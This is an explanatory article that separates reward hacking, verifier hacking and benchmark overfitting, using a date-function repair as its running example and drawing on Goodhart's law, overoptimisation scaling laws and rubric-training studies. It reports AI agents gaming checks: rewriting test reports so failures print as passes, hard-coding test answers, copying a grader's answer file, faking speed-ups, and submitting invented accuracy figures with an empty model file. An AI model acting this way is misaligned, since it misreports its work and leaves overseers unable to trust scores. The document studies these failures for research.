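# Reward hacking, verifier hacking and benchmark overfitting: how the three failures differ

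## What do the three terms mean?

Reward hacking, verifier hacking and benchmark overfitting are three ways an AI model can score well without being good at the work the score is meant to measure. Training programs use scores to adjust a model, and people later use them to decide which model to keep, release or buy. At either stage, the score may leave out something people wanted, the program that computes it may have a fault, or the tasks used to produce it may have become too familiar. Researchers often call all of these problems "reward hacking", so a report that a model "reward hacks" may not make clear what went wrong or how to fix it.

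### How a score steers a model and its developers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine language models, begins with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and receives a reward of one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random. Over many rounds, the choices that led to points become more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The *policy* is the rule that gives a choice, or a probability for each possible choice, in each situation.

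For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the choice is usually the whole response, which earns a single reward. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible responses. A training program samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model doesn't need access to the scorer's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) points out that repeated feedback is enough. A response that earns its reward through a fault in the scorer therefore gets the same reinforcement as a good one.

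In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. The reward model's score then serves as the reward.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automated check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and describes a scheme that gives a fixed reward when the check succeeds and nothing when it fails.

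Any such reward involves three things that are easy to confuse. The *intended goal* is what the developer or user wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *stated criterion* is the written rule for what earns credit, such as "all tests pass". The *verifier*, or checker, is the program, test suite or judging model that applies the criterion and returns a score.

*Training tasks* are tasks whose scores directly change the model. *Test tasks* are tasks developers use to measure it, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. Test scores don't change the model directly, but developers use them to decide what to change. Laboratories "hillclimb" by trying a change, checking the benchmarks they care about, and keeping the change if the scores rise. *Held-out tasks* are test tasks that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions. If a laboratory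 tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score on a set of test tasks, those tasks become a less independent measure of the model, even if no version trained on them. Part of the best version's lead may also be luck. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their evaluations with the set-up unchanged. Outsiders also cannot know which public benchmarks a laboratory trained on and which it held out.

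### One repair, three failures

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates. The agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. The function ignores leap days, so a span that crosses 29 February comes out one day short. The intended goal is a correct function that the company's programmers can read and change later. The stated criterion is "all tests pass". The verifier runs a test suite, reads its report, and returns 1 if the report shows no failures and 0 otherwise.

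In the first case, the agent makes every test pass, and the function gives the right answer for any pair of dates the programmers try. But the code is several hundred lines of nested special cases, with meaningless variable names and the same calendar table pasted in at four places. The next person who has to change it will do better to throw it away. The tests ran properly and the report was accurate, but the company also wanted code it could maintain, and passing all the tests didn't guarantee that. This is *reward hacking* in the narrow sense, because the agent met the stated criterion without fully achieving the intended goal. A criterion that someone optimises in place of the goal, and that only partly matches it, is a *proxy objective*.

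One ugly repair is little evidence of reward hacking, since weak programmers write tangled code too. The term fits better when pressure on the score produces such repairs. Training rewards passing tests, the repairs become more common, and the average reward rises while the company's code gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes rising reward with declining performance on the intended task as the "signature of reward hacking", citing a 2022 paper in which Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. The signature is not limited to tangled code, however, as the 2026 paper applies it to a different fault, in which a faulty verifier accepts wrong answers.

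In the second case, the agent leaves the function alone and edits the file that controls how the tests report, so that every failure prints as a pass. The leap-day bug is still there, but the verifier reads a clean report and returns 1. The criterion is not at fault this time, because "all tests pass" is false of this repair, and anyone who reran the suite with its original settings would reject it. This is *verifier hacking*, because the verifier accepted a repair that fails the stated criterion.

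Tampering is only the most blatant form of verifier hacking. Ray describes a mathematics checker that accepts the first number anywhere in a response, and a code checker that treats printed text as evidence that a program works. A model can earn reward from either without tampering with any files. The reward in RLVR is itself software, so it can contain bugs, and "optimization can learn the bug", as Ray puts it.

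For the third case, suppose that the bug comes from a public software project whose maintainers published their repair years ago. The makers of a benchmark turned the bug into a test task, and a copy of the repair ended up in the model's training data, an instance of *contamination*. The agent now reproduces the published repair almost line for line. The code is readable, and it passes the tests because it correctly fixes the bug. Then the company gives the agent new repairs of equal difficulty with equally good test suites, such as fixing a function that adds months to a date or one that finds the last working day of a quarter. The agent fails most of them. It scores higher on the old tasks than on fresh tasks of the same kind under the same checker, which is *benchmark overfitting*. Contamination is one cause. Another is picking the best of many versions on the same test tasks, which can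 lead to overfitting even when no answers have leaked.

A little notation makes the difference exact. For a task $x$ and a response $y$, let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the response meets the intended goal and 0 if not, a crude simplification, since goals usually come in degrees. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the response satisfies the stated criterion when someone applies it correctly, and let $v(x,y)$ be the verifier's verdict. The three repairs then look like this:

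- The thicket has $v = 1$ and $c = 1$, but $g = 0$.
- The doctored report has $v = 1$, but $c = 0$.
- The recalled repair has $v = c = g = 1$. The discrepancy is between two averages of $v$, one over the old test tasks and a lower one over fresh tasks.

So benchmark overfitting does not show in any single response. A programmer could study the recalled repair and find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in what people infer from the score about performance on other tasks.

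The term *false positive* recurs throughout the literature. Ray defines it as a response that the verifier accepts even though it is semantically incorrect. If we widen the term to cover any wrong or unwanted response that the verifier accepts, it includes both the thicket and the doctored report, but not the recalled repair, which is a true positive.

Lambert draws a similar line between what the textbook calls over-optimisation and ordinary overfitting. When a model overfits, two scores that measure the same task on different data diverge. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was "never quite right". This distinction separates the thicket from the recalled repair reasonably well. It is less useful for the doctored report, where the rule may be sound and the fault is in the program that applies it.

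### Goodhart's law

Writers on all three failures cite the same adage: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. His own point was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it as a means of control.

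The date function shows why. Ordinary programmers who pass the tests have usually made a sound repair, because most of them have also written tolerable code, left the test settings alone and worked the problem out for themselves. They do these things out of habit, and the tests don't require them. Once a strong search targets passing, every way of passing counts equally, including ways that were rare before.

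All three repairs fit that account, which limits its use as a diagnosis. The inference from "scores well on this benchmark" to "will do what the company wants" assumes that the score carries over to fresh tasks, that the verifier applies the criterion correctly, and that the criterion captures the goal. Goodhart's law gives reason to expect the whole inference to weaken under pressure, but it doesn't identify which assumption has failed.

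### Broad and narrow uses of "reward hacking"

The broad use goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists "avoiding reward hacking" among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is that designers write objective functions to capture an informal intent, and these functions, "or their implementation", can be gamed. The paper's first example is a buffer overflow (a programming fault that lets data spill into memory where it does not belong) in the code that computes the reward. Its second is a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. The buffer overflow is the same kind of failure as the doctored test report, while the robot is more like the thicket, on the natural reading that "no mess in view" was the rule and a clean office the goal.

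Amodei and colleagues gave Goodhart's law a smaller role than later writers do. They list it as one of six sources of reward hacking, which arises when a designer rewards a quantity that ordinarily tracks success. If a robot's cleaning is usually proportional to the bleach it uses, and the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Tampering with the machinery that computes the reward is a separate entry, and benchmark overfitting is not on the list. Another category in the paper comes closest to covering the recalled repair. It describes systems that have a correct objective but go wrong because of "insufficient or poorly curated training data", though they had in mind robots in unfamiliar surroundings rather than overused test sets.

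Ten years later the term had broadened further. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark overfitting as a form of reward hacking, alongside padding answers and flattering the user. Its classification also covers "benchmark gaming" and agents that rewrite tests. That list is hard to reconcile with the survey's formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward while degrading the true objective. The recalled repair is a good output for its own task by either standard. It fits the definition only if "the true objective" means ability across all tasks of the kind, and then the definition no longer concerns the quality of the output that earned the score.

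Other authors have narrowed the term, and not in the same direction:

- *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses it for an agent that exploits weaknesses in a verifier with only the access that a normal evaluation provides. That is verifier hacking. The paper sets it apart from "developer-assisted cheating", in which a developer deliberately leaks answers to the agent.
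- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ties it to learned reward models. It can therefore present freedom from such hacking as the key advantage of RLVR, and describe answers that pass the check without being correct as the only way left to fail. The thicket, which is correct, has no place in that scheme.
- *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents, puts "verifier hacking" in a heading and calls the same episode "reward hacking" a few lines below.

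*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, acknowledges the problem and divides "reward hacking" into four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a test suite or its visible cases, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Reported rates of "reward hacking" may therefore measure different things in different papers.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, keep the broad term but divide it in two. Either the reward is flawed and the designers need to revise it, or the environment is too loosely constrained and they need to fix a bug or enforce a rule they had left implicit. Both kinds occurred in one project, in which researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. When the reward was for damage inflicted, the agents learned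 to let enemy units regenerate their shields and then damage them again, repeatedly, which showed that the reward was flawed. In other runs, the agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's competent built-in computer player then fought in their place. Dharna and colleagues classify this case as a flawed environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, and they call the line between the two kinds "necessarily fuzzy".

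The distinction is fuzzy partly because it depends on the fix. The doctored test report could likewise fall into either category, since the company could lock the settings file, which changes the environment, or deduct points for editing it, which changes the reward. Asking which two things diverged gives an answer before anyone has chosen a fix. It can also give a different answer. In the StarCraft retreat, the scoring seems to have worked as its designers wrote it, but the rule didn't require the trained agents to do the fighting themselves. On that reading, the retreat is reward hacking in the narrow sense, although the fix changed the environment.

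Some cases remain hard to classify under the narrow definitions too. Suppose the agent writes a date function that looks up the dozen pairs of dates in the test suite, returns the right number of days for each, and returns zero for everything else. If the stated criterion is "all tests pass", the code satisfies it, and this is reward hacking because the criterion left out what mattered. If the criterion is "the function returns the correct number of days for any two dates", the code violates it, and this is verifier hacking because the suite tested too few pairs to reveal the error. Nobody can classify the code without knowing the criterion, which often was never written down.

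From here on, "reward hacking" without qualification means scoring well on a proxy objective while doing worse on the intended goal, which is the narrow sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the term in the "broad sense", which covers any gaming of a score. Many authors also use it when a finished model cheats on a task in its prompt, outside training. Researchers disagree about whether such cheating shows that training rewarded it, and the neutral name for the behaviour is *task gaming*.

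## How does training exploit a flawed objective?

The verifier correctly gave the tangled repair of the date function full marks, and training can make such repairs more common. Suppose that before training, 60% of a model's repairs pass the tests and 50% are both correct and readable. After training, 80% pass but only 40% are both correct and readable. A better verifier would not fix this, because the flaw is in the criterion it applies.

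### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this pattern into a definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be its average true reward, meaning a reward that captures the intended goal exactly. The proxy is *hackable* if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

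$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. The definition also covers broken checkers, since the proxy can be whatever number training uses. When the checker applies its criterion correctly, the definition describes reward hacking in the narrow sense.

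In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If only the attic earns reward, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves more of the house dirty. If the attic and the bedroom both earn reward and the kitchen earns none, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true value. A proxy can therefore omit something the owner values without being hackable.

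That reassurance may not hold if the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic on a random half of days, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning that at least one policy's probabilities can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the available set. Then, assuming the true reward isn't constant, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This follows because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation.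 If two non-constant linear functions don't increase in the same direction, and policies can shift in every direction, some shift will raise one function and lower the other.

The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the choice is among a finite list of policies, such as twenty finished models, and at least two of them behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, though it may not be the one the developer wrote down. Training by small adjustments looks more like the open-set case, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it because a network of fixed size can't reach every nearby policy.

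The definition is also strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find either of them. The paper gives the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. Some policy might wash them badly but solve climate change, and failing to find that policy is no cause for concern. The paper notes that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is a good reason to stop looking for an incomplete reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation, but it gives no estimate of how soon the damage starts or how bad it gets.

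### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the usual reference on how optimizing a flawed objective does damage, divides the law into four forms.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so picking the highest score partly means picking a lucky error. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better on the goal, which is still an improvement. Similarly, when the best of twenty versions leads on a benchmark, part of its lead is luck.

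However, "noise" can include factors that the measure leaves out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height leaves out speed and skill, and measuring the players again won't account for them. A benchmark score inflated by luck should fall when the same model takes fresh tasks, whereas a new group of players chosen for height will disappoint in the same way as the last. The simple model has one error term for both luck and omitted factors, so regressional Goodhart can also occur with a flawed objective.

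Extremal Goodhart is the clearest case of a flawed objective. The measure tracks the goal well in ordinary cases but not in the unusual ones that optimisation pushes towards. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths people normally write, but a reward that keeps rising with length will favour answers far beyond that range, where extra length adds nothing.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Informative answers may tend to be long because they contain more information, but padding a poor answer doesn't make it informative. An objective that rewards length is again flawed. Manheim and Garrabrant also count a teacher changing students' grades as causal Goodhart, but that case is closer to the doctored test report because the record itself is false.

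*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. In a possibly apocryphal story, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The rule was at fault, because breeding would have earned the bounty even if officials counted every snake correctly. Other agents might forge the count instead. The adversarial form is therefore defined by who applies the pressure, and it includes failures of either the criterion or the checker.

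When a measure contains random error, optimising it too far can reduce the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Which law holds depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Long-tailed discrepancies, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, favour the strong law. A falling true reward therefore does not prove that the criterion omitted something.

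### Gao's curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can optimise a learned proxy before the true reward falls. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

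They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model alone, draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. Best-of-$n$ has a known divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms. Writing $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and setting the starting model's gold reward to zero, they found that two formulas fitted the gold reward:

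$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for best-of-$n$, the gold reward is $d - 0.1d^2$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, returns to zero at $d = 10$, and falls to $-2.4$ at $d = 12$, which is worse than with no optimisation.

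These numbers only illustrate the shape. A distance of 5 means a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, while the experiments went up to 60,000 samples, a distance of about 3.2. With $\beta = 0.2$ the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, or roughly 1,400 samples, well within that range. The researchers proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at data up to 1,000 samples, so the later result at 60,000, where it held, was a real test of the formula.

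The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently because the loss grows with $\log d$ instead of $d$. The curve can't be accurate very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a given distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as regressional Goodhart, and expect that extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for $\beta$, and so for the eventual decline. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, as would be expected if they stay reliable further from their training data. These are interpretations of fitted coefficients, and no experiment in the paper isolates the two effects.

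The evidence also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between criterion and checker. A learned reward model is both at once, since nobody wrote down the rule it applies. The proxy is a faulty checker if the rule is "whatever the gold model prefers", but a flawed objective if the rule is the proxy's own score. Either way, the experiment covers only the gap between the proxy and its labels. The paper acknowledges that its set-up could not measure the further gap between those labels and what people actually want.

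### What later work confirmed and revised

The curves come from older, GPT-3-era models, but their general shape has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results too, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and had half the error of a quadratic curve.

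*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall when a language model marks answers against a checklist. A weaker judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge marked answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge climbed to 72%. Both judges used the same checklist, so most of this divergence is evidence of verifier hacking.

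Gao and colleagues had seen that more preference data helped, without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of human comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further divergence adds risk and can't raise the ceiling. A developer who wants to double the useful divergence needs roughly the square of the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. But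 Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, and their "human" comparisons came from a model.

A more accurate judge can be a worse source of reward. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. One reasoning judge was a better source of reward after 250 training steps, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300, when it was 82.3%.

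The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The gold reference was also a learned model that answered immediately. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by immediate-answer judges won only 42. Their result is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be misleading when choosing a judge for training, but much weaker evidence about which stories people would like.

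### Training against a rubric

None of these experiments cleanly distinguishes between an objective that omits something and a checker that misapplies the objective. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, comes closest. It studies training on open-ended questions in medicine and science, where no program can check an answer. Each prompt has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a language model acts as the verifier, deciding which criteria an answer meets.

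Let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier judges that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the answer should have and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An invented rubric for answering a parent's question about a baby's fever gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for listing signs of dehydration and 2 for mentioning fluids. Recommending aspirin has a weight of −2, and an answer that avoids it earns 2 points. An answer that covers urgent care and dehydration and avoids aspirin scores 10 out of 12, or 0.83. Adding a sentence about fluids would raise the score to 1. The score would stay the same if the answer also included three false sentences about teething, because no criterion covers them.

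The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four separate runs, using a weak verifier and a strong one in each of two fields, medicine and science. They compared both verifiers with the majority verdict of a reference panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

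Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the model 25 steps apart to find out how much of the learning was real. For each pair, they took the criteria that the training verifier credited in the later version but not in the earlier one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. It is conservative because the rejection must be unanimous.

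| Field | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, then, most of the new credit the model was earning under the weak verifier was undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar climb in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the weak-verifier model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-verifier model finished at 0.316.

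The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The verifiers gave full credit to answers that met only part of a compound requirement, only implied the required claim, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

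Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have the model write an answer, and compute how much less probability it gives that answer when the rubric is absent. This gap narrows while the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training verifier's score kept rising.

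### A better checker and a worse answer

The problem so far is verifier failure, and the stronger verifier removed much of it. The researchers then had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained under the stronger verifier with answers from the base model, the same model before this training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

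The same three judges made both comparisons, so a difference in their ability can't explain the reversal. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. Average answer length had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, because the answers satisfied more of the rubric but were worse.

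Mahmoud and colleagues suspect an imbalance in what rubrics contain. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check for the absence of errors or other unwanted material. A rubric's author can list ten facts that a good answer should include, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing a bad answer might add. During training, satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while that of the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

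The link to factual errors is weaker than those figures suggest. For a given prompt, versions of the model that satisfied more presence criteria made more claims and more wrong claims. But the proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with how many presence criteria were satisfied. The number of errors seems to have risen because the model made more claims at about the same error rate.

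The "rubric-free" judges still received instructions. The prompt asked them to rate conciseness and relevance separately, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but the rubrics neglected them, so a looser prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. On HealthBench, whose criteria give 22.5% of their weight to absence, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

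The paper lists three limitations. The judges are all models and may share blind spots with the verifiers. The evidence for the imbalance is correlational, because no one retrained with a different proportion of absence criteria. Each configuration was trained with only one seed, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

A second group has since reproduced the medical reversal but disputes the explanation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised a model's coverage score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score for appropriate advice fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and training had not used. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

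The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum. When scores for separate criteria are added together, a model can miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. The paper tests this before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Training with the same criteria, word for word, but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none, which is evidence against length alone as the cause.

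This is stronger causal evidence than the earlier correlations, because only the method of combining the criteria changed. It doesn't rule out missing penalties as a second cause. The full method, which also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Training on rubrics doesn't always produce the reversal. In writing and dialogue, two rubric-free judges both preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%, so they disagreed almost completely about whether training had made those answers worse.

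## How does a model exploit the checker?

The models trained on rubrics exploited a weak verifier without tampering with it. An agent that can open files and run commands has more ways to get undeserved credit, because its checker is often made up of ordinary files and programs, some on the machine where the agent works.

### What a checker consists of

The checker for the date function includes test code that calls the function on particular pairs of dates and compares the results with a list of expected answers. The tests run in an environment that includes the operating system, the installed libraries, the settings, the clock and perhaps an internet connection. Another small program turns the test report into a score. If the company also wanted to grade readability, it might add a judging model to rate the repair.

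Any of these parts can fail while the others work. The test code may try too few dates. The expected answers may be wrong, or may be in a folder the agent can open. The environment may let the agent edit the settings or download the maintainers' published fix. The scoring program may search for the word "passed" anywhere in the output, and the judging model may accept a confident explanation as proof that the function works.

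### The main kinds of exploit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts exploits by AI agents into six categories: tampering, leakage, special-casing, proxy gaming, sequence manipulation and denial of evaluation. The categories describe what the agent does, and one run can fall into several of them.

*Tampering* alters what the checker measures. Examples include the agent that made every failing test print as a pass, and any agent that edits a scoring script. In a task to speed up a program, one agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up "without needing the underlying code to be substantially faster". Tampering doesn't raise the score if the checker discards the change. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents editing test files on a coding benchmark, but the scoring system restored the original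 files before grading.

*Leakage* means getting the expected answer without doing the work. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if it searches the log itself. OpenAI's o3 found an index file belonging to the grader and copied the identifiers in two steps. This is closer to contamination than to a false positive, because the answers were right. It would be a false positive only if the stated criterion required the agent to derive them.

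*Special-casing* satisfies only the cases the checker tries, as the date function with a dozen stored answers did. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily agents cheat to pass an automated check. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The instruction came close to making the visible tests the stated criterion, so some of this cheating may be reward hacking in the narrow sense.

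*Proxy gaming* exploits a shallow check. An agent may produce output with the right format and little content, or text that the checking program misreads. *Sequence manipulation* skips required steps and fabricates their results. A shallow check can make fabrication easy, as in one run by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The task was to prepare some data, train a small model on it and report the model's accuracy. The agent read the script that checked submissions and worked out that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed every visible check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. This is verifier hacking, because an empty file doesn't meet the criterion under any reasonable reading.

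*Denial of evaluation* means crashing, stalling or exhausting the grader to avoid a bad score. This helps the agent only if the grader gives credit by default when it breaks. Thaman's grader gives no credit in that case, but Thaman still records the attempts.

A judging model can also be misled, but these categories cover that only loosely because Thaman's graders are programs. An answer may include a claim that someone has already verified it, instructions to the judge, or material that the judge can't make sense of but accepts anyway.

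### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

The exploits in this list can also be divided into *reward gaming* and *reward tampering*, a distinction Jan Leike and colleagues made in a 2018 research agenda on learning rewards from people. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to unwanted behaviour, without changing the function. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues later divided tampering by whether the agent changes the reward function or corrupts the information that goes into it.

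Storing answers in the date function is gaming, because the test suite still runs as its programmers built it. Editing the suite's settings is tampering. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented figures are harder to classify, because the agent left the checking script alone but gave it false information.

Verifier hacking includes both gaming and tampering. Persuading an unmodified judge with nonsense is gaming, while doctoring the test report is tampering. Writing the tangled but correct date function is also gaming, although its checker made no mistake. So knowing that an agent gamed a reward isn't enough to tell whether the criterion or the checker was at fault. The older distinction between gaming and tampering does show whether access was the problem. Locking the settings file would have prevented the doctored report, but it wouldn't fix a test suite that tries only a dozen pairs of dates.

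### How often agents take the shortcut

Thaman built the benchmark to find out whether agents exploit a task when an honest solution is available. The main tasks belong to four families: building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps. Agents attempt the tasks one at a time or in chains of up to seven, where later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones. The prompt describes the work but doesn't mention monitoring or evaluation.

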